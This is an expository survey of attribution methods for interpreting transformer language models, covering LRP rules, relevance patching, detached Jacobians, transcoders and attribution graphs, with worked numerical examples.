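where f is the quantity to explain, y_j is the head's output at position j, and q_j holds the scores that position j gives to the tokens it reads. Cov_j is the covariance between those scores and the tokens' vectors x, with the attention weights serving as probabilities. The term arises because a token affects the head twice, through its content and through its score. When the high-scoring tokens also carry content that raises the output, the inputs get more credit than the output had. Ali and colleagues eliminated the leftover by treating the attention weights as constants, and they treated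 the divisor in normalisation the same way.

### A rule for each nonlinear step

More recent work has extended this treatment to the whole transformer. Arora et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. list nearly the same rules. In the table, Freeze( ) marks the frozen quantity.

| Step | Forward computation | The same value, rewritten for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | x / √(ε + mean of x²) | x / Freeze(√(ε + mean of x²)) |
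| SiLU | x × σ(x) | x × Freeze(σ(x)) |
| Attention | Σ_j A_ij v_j | Σ_j Freeze(A_ij) v_j |
| Product in a gated MLP | p × q | ½ (p × q) + ½ Freeze(p × q) |

Unless the normalisation divisor is frozen, the credits for the numbers being normalised add up to zero. Take the vector (3, 4) and suppose the output is its first number after normalisation, 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Doubling both numbers would leave the output unchanged, so multiplying each number by its gradient gives credits that cancel: 0.54 for the 3 and −0.54 for the 4. With the divisor frozen at 3.54, the 3 gets 0.85 and the 4 gets 0. The credits now add up to the output, but they ignore the fact that the 4 made the output smaller by enlarging the divisor.

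SiLU multiplies its input x by σ(x). At x = 2, its output is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09, so input times gradient gives 2.18, which is more than the output. Freezing σ(2) at 0.88 makes the slope 0.88, and input times gradient then equals the output, 1.76. The same method works for GELU, which multiplies x by the standard normal CDF instead of σ(x).

With the attention weights frozen, a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors v_j. Each position gets credit for the part it supplied, and the queries and keys get none. Arras and colleagues trace this choice to earlier work on recurrent networks, where it was called "signal-take-all" because the signal gets all the credit when it is multiplied by a gate.

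**Products.** The half rule gives each factor half of the credit. In the table's last row, the two halves add up to the original product, so the forward pass doesn't change. The frozen half contributes no gradient, so every gradient through the product is halved.

In the toy model from the first section, the gated neuron N has g = 2, u = 3 and an activation of 5.28. The half rule gives 2.64 each to g and u. Head H produced all of g and two thirds of u, so it gets 2.64 + 1.76 = 4.40 through N, and the last token gets 0.88. Adding the direct paths brings H to 6.40 and the last token to 1.88. When we froze the whole gate SiLU(g) instead, H got 5.52 and the last token 2.76.

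Both pairs add up to 8.28, so conservation alone can't show which is right. ALTI-Logit, which Arras and colleagues compare with LRP, never traces credit back through MLPs, yet its numbers also add up to the logit, apart from biases. It credits each MLP layer with whatever that layer wrote and traces only the attention paths to the tokens.

### Why the total survives a gated layer

The proof that Arora and colleagues give for a gated MLP needs only the product rule. Freeze σ(g) at its value s, and write one neuron as

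a(x) = s × g(x) × u(x), with g(x) = Σ_i G_i x_i and u(x) = Σ_i U_i x_i.

The gradient with respect to one input coordinate is

∂a/∂x_i = s × (G_i u + U_i g).

Multiplying by x_i and summing over i turns Σ_i G_i x_i back into g and Σ_i U_i x_i back into u, so

Σ_i x_i ∂a/∂x_i = s × (g u + u g) = 2a.

The inputs get exactly twice the neuron's credit, and halving the gradient corrects this. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives the same factor. Doubling every input multiplies a by 4 = 2², so a has degree 2, and the sum of its inputs times their gradients is 2a. Without the half rule, credit would double at each gated MLP along a path, so a path through five of them would get 32 times its proper credit. Freezing all of SiLU(g) needs no half rule, because only u varies and the neuron has degree 1.

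The result for one layer extends to the whole model. Under the rules, every step multiplies its input by a matrix that is constant for this prompt. A backward pass multiplies the same matrices together, so the embeddings times their gradients add up to the logit. The sum also holds for any complete cross-section of the model, such as the residual stream at every position after layer 10. It doesn't hold for top neurons from several layers, because adding their scores would count some credit twice, as happens with attribution patching scores.

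The proof fails when the model has bias terms. Adding a bias of 1 to u in the toy neuron makes u = 4 and the activation 1.76 × 4 = 7.05. The half rule gives 3.52 each to g and u. All of g's share goes back to the inputs, but only three quarters of u's share (2.64) does, because the bias supplies the other quarter of u. The inputs get 6.17 in total, and the remaining 0.88 goes to the bias. Arras and colleagues note that the token credits equal the logit exactly only if every bias in the model is set to zero, so zeroing the biases is a useful way to check an implementation. Llama 3 has no biases in its linear layers, while GPT-2 and Pythia do.

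### Passing credit through the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't freeze attention patterns. It applies the half rule to the product of attention weights and values, so the weights get half of a head's credit. The credit then has to go back through the softmax to the scores. For this step AttnLRP uses input times gradient. If z_i is the score for position i and R_i the credit of its weight A_i, the score gets

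R(z_i) = z_i × (R_i − A_i × Σ_k R_k).

Another half rule splits each attention score's credit equally between the query and the key. The version that freezes the attention weights, which *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls CP-LRP, gives those weights no credit, so it doesn't use the softmax rule.

The softmax rule does not conserve credit. The head from the previous section has scores of 6 and 0 and a first weight of 0.9975. If that weight has a credit of 1, its score gets 6 × (1 − 0.9975) = 0.015 and the other score gets 0, so more than 98% of the credit is lost. This happens because the softmax is flat there, which also made attribution patching miss important queries and keys. Arras and colleagues defend the rule by comparing the lost credit with the credit a bias absorbs. A softmax whose inputs are all 0 still produces nonzero weights, so part of its output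 doesn't come from its inputs, and that part may reasonably absorb credit. This defence is fair for a head that spreads its attention evenly, but it seems less convincing for the head in the example, which attends to one token because that token's score is high.

The half rule also halves the credit that passes through the values, so in AttnLRP a path through the values of three attention heads keeps an eighth of the credit it would have with frozen attention weights.

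### Relevance patching

LRP started as a set of special rules for each type of layer, and the first public implementation of AttnLRP overwrites the backward function of every layer in the network. Arras and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary, because a modified gradient gives the same credits. The reason is a change of variable. Define the coefficient of a unit as its credit divided by its activation, ρ = R / a. Leaving out ε, the rule for linear layers becomes

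ρ_i = Σ_j w_ij ρ_j,

which is how an ordinary backward pass sends gradients through a linear layer. For SiLU, LRP hands the output's credit to the input unchanged, and dividing by the input gives ρ_in = σ(x) × ρ_out, the gradient with σ(x) frozen. For a product p × q, half the credit divided by p gives ρ_p = ½ q × ρ_out, which is half the ordinary gradient. A few lines of code that freeze the right quantities therefore turn standard backpropagation into LRP. Multiplying each activation by its modified gradient gives the credit.

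Relevance patching (RelP) puts this coefficient into the attribution patching formula. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues and Arora and colleagues developed it concurrently. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the paired input x′ and record the activation v(x′) of every node.
2. Run the model on x with the frozen rules in place, and record v(x).
3. Compute the measure m, such as a logit difference, and run one backward pass from it. The modified gradient that arrives at a node is its coefficient ρ(v).
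4. Score each node by (v(x) − v(x′)) · ρ(v).
5. Average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes with the highest scores as the circuit.

For prompts with no natural paired input, Arora and colleagues drop step 1 and use v(x) · ρ(v), which is equivalent to using a paired input whose activations are all zero. RelP takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching, while the integrated gradients that both teams compared it with used ten steps.

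In the toy model, patching head H changes its output from 2 to 0. The coefficient is 3.20 with the half rule, so RelP estimates an effect of 6.40. This is closer to the true effect of 7.28 than attribution patching's estimate of 12.07. RelP also agreed with real patching better than attribution patching did in most of the comparisons that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran.

Conservation doesn't carry over to paired scores, however. The proof shows that activation times coefficient sums to m(x). With a paired input x′, the scores sum to m(x) minus the frozen map applied to x′. That map uses the gates from x, so its output at x′ generally isn't m(x′). In the toy model, where the two inputs differ only in the first token, the token scores sum to 6.40, but the measure changes by 7.28. RelP with pairs is better understood as an estimate of patching that uses the gradient from a conserving method.

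The name RelP also covers different sets of frozen quantities. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but didn't use it in their experiments. They froze the normalisation divisor and the activation curve in all models, and applied the half rule only in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, since their GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated products. Gradients still ran through the attention softmax, so the credits were not conserved even with a zero baseline. Arora and colleagues did freeze the attention patterns. A RelP result therefore needs a note on which rules produced it.

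### A whole model as one linear map

James Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows how to use the freezing rules to compute the entire matrix that maps a prompt's input embeddings to the model's final output vector, rather than tracing one logit. Golden observes that each operation in a typical open-weight transformer has the form A(x) × x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. He freezes A(x) in the normalisation, the activation function and the attention softmax. For Llama 3's gated MLP he freezes all of SiLU(g) and lets the gradient flow only through u, so he needs no half rule.

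Differentiating the output vector y with respect to each token's embedding x_i then gives one matrix per token, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian:

y = Σ_i J_i × x_i.

In Llama 3.2 3B, each J_i is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, so the map for an eight-token prompt contains about 75 million numbers. Computing it took around 10 seconds on a single GPU.

Golden tested the equation on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", using two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The relative error, the spread of the reconstruction error divided by the spread of the output, was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. A revised version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B. The ordinary Jacobian, with nothing frozen, gave a reconstruction far from the actual output.

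The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, which suggests that the remaining error is rounding, as the algebra predicts. The experiment therefore confirms that Golden froze the right quantities but reveals little about how the models work. An exact linear map for one input is also easy to construct. For any function that outputs y for input x, the matrix y xᵀ / (xᵀx) maps x to y exactly, yet it contains no information beyond x and y. Golden's map is more interesting because he built it from the model's own weights, not because it is accurate.

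The map also fails as soon as the input changes. In the toy model with the whole gate frozen, halving the first token from (4, 0) to (2, 0) gives a prediction of 1 + 1.76 + 2.76 = 5.52. The real logit is 3.46, because the gate partly closes while the map keeps it fixed. A ReLU network without biases is linear in a small region around each input, so its map stays valid there. A transformer's map holds only at the exact input it was computed for, and Golden writes that it would be extremely different even a short distance away. Every new prompt therefore needs a new map, though he adds that the map's sensitivity matters less for language models, since real prompts only land on a discrete set of embeddings.

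The useful information in the map is in its structure. Golden split each matrix into its strongest input and output directions and found that a few directions dominated. For the Marin prompt, input directions decoded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and output directions to possible next words such as "most". He also took the map for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer and blended its output into the model's processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This experiment was a pilot with one example for each of three models. It also illustrates a limit of the map, which kept producing the bridge even when the input was unrelated to it.

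### A graph that includes attention scores

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, object that LRP's rules are heuristics that give different scores, and that nobody can say what a score means or which rule is better. They try to derive a single graph from two facts about the architecture. The residual stream is a sum, and attention heads and MLPs are both lookups that compute scores, turn them into selection weights, and add up stored values using those weights. The entries are the positions a head reads from or the neurons in an MLP, where each neuron's value is the fixed vector it writes.

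The UNPACK procedure needs one forward pass and no gradients. It first credits each head and MLP with what its output adds to the target logit. It then divides each component's credit among its entries in proportion to what they supplied, and passes each entry's share to the earlier components that built it. A neuron's value is a fixed parameter, so its credit goes only to whatever raised or lowered its score. A head reads its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so UNPACK splits its credit equally among the three. These steps repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings.

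The graph therefore covers attention scores, unlike graphs that come from frozen attention patterns, and two thirds of each head's credit goes to the components behind its queries and keys. UNPACK does this by skipping the softmax and assigning a position's credit directly to that position's score, whether or not changing the score would alter the weight. This avoids AttnLRP's loss of credit in saturated heads, but a component that helps by lowering a competing position's score gets little credit for the head's choice. The split into equal thirds is a convention that doesn't follow from either of the two architectural facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such choices and report that the results are stable when they vary them.

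Credit is also conserved only approximately, because UNPACK drops biases and limits how much credit can grow when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two components add 5 and −4 to a score whose credit is 1, exact division would give them 5 and −4 units of credit, and credits this large would compound over many layers. UNPACK instead divides by at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute sizes, here 7.2, so the components get 0.69 and −0.56, which total 0.14 instead of 1. The limit applies whenever the negative contributions exceed a ninth of the positive ones, which is probably common.

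Chen and colleagues tested the graph in three ways:

- **Links between components.** In Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they removed a component's output from what later heads or MLPs read and measured the damage to the model's predictions. The graph's scores ranked the damage well, with average rank correlations within a layer between 0.72 and 0.96.
- **Routes.** They compared the graph with the hand-made IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where some heads copy a name to the output and others suppress the repeated name. The suppressing heads had a median rank of 1 among the inputs to the copying heads' queries and 10 among the inputs to their keys, which matches the circuit. These rankings left out heads in layer 0, and including them made some ranks worse.
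- **Tokens.** On 300 sentences, they blanked out tokens in order of credit, from most to least and from least to most, and measured the gap between the two curves of the target's probability. UNPACK scored 0.085, AttnLRP 0.066, CP-LRP 0.049 and a random order about 0. Information Flow Routes, an earlier method without signed scores, reached 0.084, so UNPACK's lead over it is negligible.

All of these models have ungated MLPs, so the tests don't show how the approach would divide credit between the two readings of a gated neuron.

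The layer-0 components had high credit on every prompt. To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared the IOI prompts with control prompts in which no name repeats, so there is nothing to suppress. Between layers 2 and 6, the components of the hand-made circuit appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. The layer-0 components appeared almost as often on the control prompts as on the IOI prompts. Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, which contributes to every answer without being specific to the task. They needed the control prompts to see this difference, so they could not use the credits alone to separate the components that do the task from those that are always active in a task about ordering years, for which they had no suitable controls.

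## Replacing MLPs with sparse features

Freezing a gate makes an MLP linear on one prompt, but credit still goes to the model's own neurons. Other researchers replace the MLP with a transcoder, whose units are learned features, most of which are inactive on any given token. Each feature is still nonlinear, because it outputs zero until its input is large enough. But the path from one feature to the next contains only sums, matrix products, and attention patterns and norms, which are frozen as in the previous section's methods. The direct effect of one feature on another's input is therefore linear.

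### Tracing a feature through an MLP

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) already supply features, but it is hard to connect one SAE feature to another across an MLP. Suppose we train one SAE on the input of an MLP and another on its output, and want to know which input features switch on a particular output feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), point out that an SAE feature is usually a combination of a great many neurons, so the connection runs through all of them, each with its own curve. A gradient gives a number for one prompt:

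credit = z × ∂z′/∂z

where z is the activation of the input feature and z′ that of the output feature. The slope ∂z′/∂z runs through the MLP, so it changes with the prompt just as z does. On one text, a feature for Polish surnames might drive the output feature. From that text alone, we can't tell whether English surnames would drive it too, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires while the output feature stays off.

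A transcoder avoids this because it stands in for the whole MLP. It is a wide network with one hidden layer:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the MLP's input and z now holds the activations of all the features. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc that determines how strongly it fires, and a decoder vector, a column of W_dec that it writes into the residual stream. Training minimises

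‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the imitation. The second adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A transcoder is itself an MLP with a ReLU, so it may not be clear why it should be easier to trace through than the MLP it replaces. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that sparsity gives the transcoder hidden units that people can interpret. An analyst can stop at each unit, name it, and treat its ReLU as part of the node. The same could be done with the model's own neurons if they were equally easy to interpret, so the case for transcoders rests partly on the claim that neurons are hard to interpret, a claim that researchers now dispute.

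With transcoders in place, the contribution of a feature s to a feature t in a later layer, at the same token and leaving out normalisation, is

contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s its decoder vector and e_t the encoder vector of t. If d_s = (0.5, 0.25) and e_t = (1, 2), the dot product is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. An activation of 4 then adds 4 to the input of t, and an activation of 1 adds 1. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product stays the same on every text, a property that Ge and colleagues call edge invariance.

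We can look for what activates a transcoder feature without running the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably fires on European surnames, mainly Polish ones. They also compared 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. With samples this small, the results suggest only that transcoder features are no less interpretable than SAE features.

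The fixed part of an edge is less informative than it first looks, though. All features share one residual stream, so almost any two of them have a nonzero dot product, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from their own, more elaborate transcoder and counted how often connected pairs were active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive connections, a significant proportion linked features that never were. They call this interference. To suppress it, they multiply each dot product by

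E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over many tokens, so that pairs which fire together rank higher. The connections of a "say a game name" feature then became much easier to interpret. However, this weighting also erases real inhibition. If one feature always shuts another off, the two never fire together and their connection gets a weight of zero.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders, trained one for each layer, tend to produce long chains of near-identical features because models often repeat a computation across layers. In many models, residual stream vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so older information shrinks relative to the rest unless later layers write it again. Each layer that does so needs its own feature for that information.

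In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In a five-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has one encoder vector and three decoder vectors, for layers 3, 4 and 5. The activations at layer ℓ, and the reconstruction ŷ of that layer's MLP output y, are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_k W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for all layers k up to and including ℓ.

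JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold that each feature learns, and leaves its input unchanged above it. The training loss is the sum of two parts:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ × a_i(ℓ))

where i runs over the features of a layer, λ and c are settings chosen by the researcher, and ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Multiplying by this length means that the network can't lower the penalty by halving an activation and doubling the decoder. The tanh flattens out near 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features. The ‖z‖₁ penalty of the simple transcoder keeps growing with the size of an activation, so it also shrinks the activations of features that ought to fire strongly.

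Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's frontier models. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but its error is higher, at 21.7%, so about a fifth of the MLPs' output is missing from the reconstruction.

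### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model substitutes the CLT's reconstructions for every MLP output and runs the attention layers as usual. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes trivial predictions. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. Errors compound because each CLT layer receives a residual stream that earlier errors have already altered, and the CLT was not trained on such streams.

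Because a model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and, at every layer and position, the difference between the MLP output and the CLT output. If the MLP output is (2.0, 1.0) and the CLT output is (1.7, 1.1), the difference is (0.3, −0.1). The local model adds these differences back as constants and uses the recorded patterns and denominators, so all its activations and logits equal the original's.

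This equality holds by construction, like that of Golden's matrices in the previous section. The important measure is how much of the computation goes through the features rather than the constants. Even if most of it goes through the features, they might compute the output differently from the MLPs, so researchers have to test this by perturbing both models.

### Edges and the attribution graph

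An attribution graph for a prompt has four kinds of nodes: the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the logits of candidate next tokens, and the error nodes. Each layer and position has an error node, which holds the constant that the local model adds there. Nothing in the graph feeds into an error node, so tracing backward through the graph stops when it reaches one.

The edge from feature s to feature t is the direct effect of s on the input of t:

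A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

where ℓ runs over the layers to which s writes before t reads, and d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector of s for layer ℓ. J(ℓ) is the frozen Jacobian. It describes how a change in the stream where s writes reaches the stream where t reads, if we hold attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs constant. Holding the MLP outputs constant removes every path through another feature, since such paths appear in the graph as chains of edges. The remaining paths either stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads. Each head on a path multiplies the signal by its attention weight and its OV matrix.

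Take the vectors from before, with s at an earlier token than t and a single attention head connecting them. The head gives the earlier token a weight of 0.6, its OV matrix is the identity, and the normalisation before t divides by 2. The Jacobian then multiplies everything by 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, and with an activation of 4 the edge is

4 × 0.3 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2) = 4 × 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.2.

If the head had attended to the earlier token with a weight of 0.2, the edge would have been 0.4. The graph shows the actual edge of 1.2 but not why the weight was 0.6.

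A feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. If t also receives 0.9 from a token embedding and −0.3 from an error node, its pre-activation is 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.8. If its threshold is 1, it fires with an activation of 1.8. The edges account for the whole pre-activation because the CLT, unlike the simple transcoder above, has no bias terms.

One backward pass from a node gives all the edges that end there, so computation grows with the number of active features. At 88 features per token, a 20-token prompt needs roughly 1,760 backward passes. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues can start from the logits and trace back only from the nodes that seem most influential so far.

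### Influence, scores and pruning

The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues measure the influence of each node on the logit along all paths. They replace every edge with its absolute value, then divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. If Â is the matrix of these shares, Â² holds the shares along paths of two edges, Â³ those along paths of three, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

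B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I.

A small example graph has one token, two features S and T, a logit, and an error node feeding each feature. S has an activation of 4, and T is the feature we just computed.

| Node | Incoming edges | Shares after dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|
| S | 3 from the token, 1 from an error node | 0.75, 0.25 |
| T | 1.2 from S, 0.9 from the token, −0.3 from an error node | 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 |
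| Logit | 3 from T, 1 from S | 0.75, 0.25 |

The influence of T on the logit is 0.75. The influence of S is 0.625, the sum of 0.25 directly and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 through T. The token's influence is 0.75, the sum of 0.625 × 0.75 through S and 0.75 × 0.375 through T, and the error nodes have the remaining 0.25. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, the −0.3 counts the same as +0.3, so influence measures how much a node matters but not whether it helped or hindered the answer.

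Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out the two scores that summarise a graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the logit that starts at the tokens and not at error nodes, here 0.75. The completeness score asks, for each node, what share of its input comes from tokens and features, and averages the answers using the nodes' influence as weights. The shares are 1 for the logit, 0.875 for T and 0.75 for S, so the score is

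(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.625 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.625) = 0.89.

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because an error node anywhere along a path counts against the whole path. The completeness score gives partial credit when most of a node's input is explained.

Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs do better than per-layer transcoders mainly because they shorten paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. In one pair of example graphs with 10 million features each, the average path length is 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. In another pair, the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37, respectively, while the completeness scores are nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. These figures appear alongside single prompts, so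 they may not be averages over the 260 test prompts, though the averages also favoured the CLT.

Path length could explain most of the gap in replacement scores. If 80% of the input to each node came from tokens and features and a path had 2.3 steps, about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 of the influence would avoid error nodes. With 78% and 3.7 steps, the result is 0.78^3.7 = 0.40. These estimates are close to the actual scores, but the check is rough because the path lengths and the scores come from different prompts.

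Shorter paths can also hide steps in the model's computation. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this, so it is misleading if the original model does work that way.

Pruning then makes the graph small enough to read. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It recomputes influence on what is left, scores each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the top edges until they account for 98%. The number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the deleted nodes as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA",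 which the model completes with "SG", different thresholds gave these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ge and colleagues' earlier method, Hierarchical Attribution, prunes during the backward pass by stopping the gradient at any node whose attribution score falls below a threshold. A node's score therefore excludes influence that passes through discarded nodes. On 20 prompts from the indirect object identification task, the method recovered more of the logit than pruning after a complete backward pass did, at every circuit size they tried.

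### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model continues with "DAG", a single token. The organisation is fictional, so the model has to build the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" for a token starting with D and "say _A" for one with A as its second letter. These activate a "say DAG" feature, partly through "say DA_", and also raise the "DAG" logit directly. The step from a word to its letter crosses token positions, so attention heads carry it, as in the worked edge above. Each word also has a direct edge to the logit, through attention heads only. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of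 one also raise the "DAG" logit. The model needs these to produce an acronym and to account for the N already there.

"National" has little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the graph omits because it holds those patterns fixed. Otherwise the graph agreed with their interventions. When they reversed the sign of the features for one word, the corresponding letter features weakened.

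The diagram is much simpler than the graph it summarises. Its boxes are "supernodes", groups of features that the researchers put together by hand. For instance, three features fire on "Digital", each for different capitalisations and contexts. The researchers merged them because all three feed the same later nodes and only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

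Merging is necessary because CLT features are often narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say during" feature would be. They found none, and the features seemed to become more specialised as the CLT grew. A larger CLT therefore reduces the error nodes but requires more grouping by hand.

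### Error nodes and silent features

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written with scrambled letters and capitals, which the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the team couldn't find out what activated the refusal features. The prompt is unlike the CLT's training text, and reconstruction is probably worst on such text. This matters for safety research because unusual inputs designed to get around a model's training are among those it most needs to explain.

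Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so the graph leaves them out and doesn't show why the model didn't decline. The team found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and examining the features active in at least one of them. This requires some idea of what to compare, so the method loses some of its appeal as a way to explore without a hypothesis.

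### Training costs and open tools

A CLT needs much more memory than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because each feature has a decoder for every later layer. In a model with L layers, the CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate about 3,844 hours, which is 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times the size. They found that with equal training compute, CLTs still matched or beat per-layer transcoders, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same quality.

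Storage is also a problem. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a joint report on replicating the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues put the space needed to store the activations of a billion tokens from every layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 130 terabytes. Smaller research groups can instead use a buffer that they refill during training. The original team had found that a CLT was much worse if they did not shuffle the training tokens thoroughly. In the joint report, leaving out shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the final result, which matters to groups that cannot store all the activations.

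The joint report also describes circuit-tracer, an open-source library from participants in Anthropic's fellows programme that builds attribution graphs for public models. It started with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and later added Qwen3-4B and support for CLTs. By the time of the report, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that runs the method without any setup. In one graph, for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and there is also a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

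Lindsey and colleagues compared designs with about the same number of parameters on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically so. Training a set of per-layer transcoders further to match the whole model's output reduced the divergence between the two output distributions from 0.33 to 0.20, but lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a linear shortcut from a transcoder's input to its output also reduced the reconstruction error but did not generally raise the score. Lindsey and colleagues think the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. Choosing a transcoder by its reconstruction error alone may therefore lead to worse graphs.

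Per-layer transcoders have so far been used to trace larger open models than CLTs have. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used circuit-tracer on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 163,840 features for each layer. They tested whether a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has already chosen "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Only this model reliably chose "an" where it was correct, but similar features appeared in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The experiments fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and take about a day on one with 140, although Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 terabytes of disk space. They note that circuit research on open models above 8 billion parameters is still rare, partly for lack of public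 transcoders.

### Sharing the sparsity budget across layers

Cross-Layer TopK, from Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance, addresses a weakness in how CLTs are made sparse. With JumpReLU and a penalty, researchers have to search for a penalty that gives the number of active features they want. A TopK rule keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each layer, but some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features per layer in Qwen3-8B-Base, about 5 to 12% of the MLP output was unexplained in the first few layers, compared with over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

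Zhuo and colleagues rank all of a token's features together, across all 36 layers, by activation times decoder length. They keep the top 360 and set the rest to zero. During training, the layers in the middle came to use more of the budget, up to 14.4 features in layer 16, while the last layer used 0.9. Each version of the CLT has 32,768 features per layer, about 1.2 million in all:

| Activation rule | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
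|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
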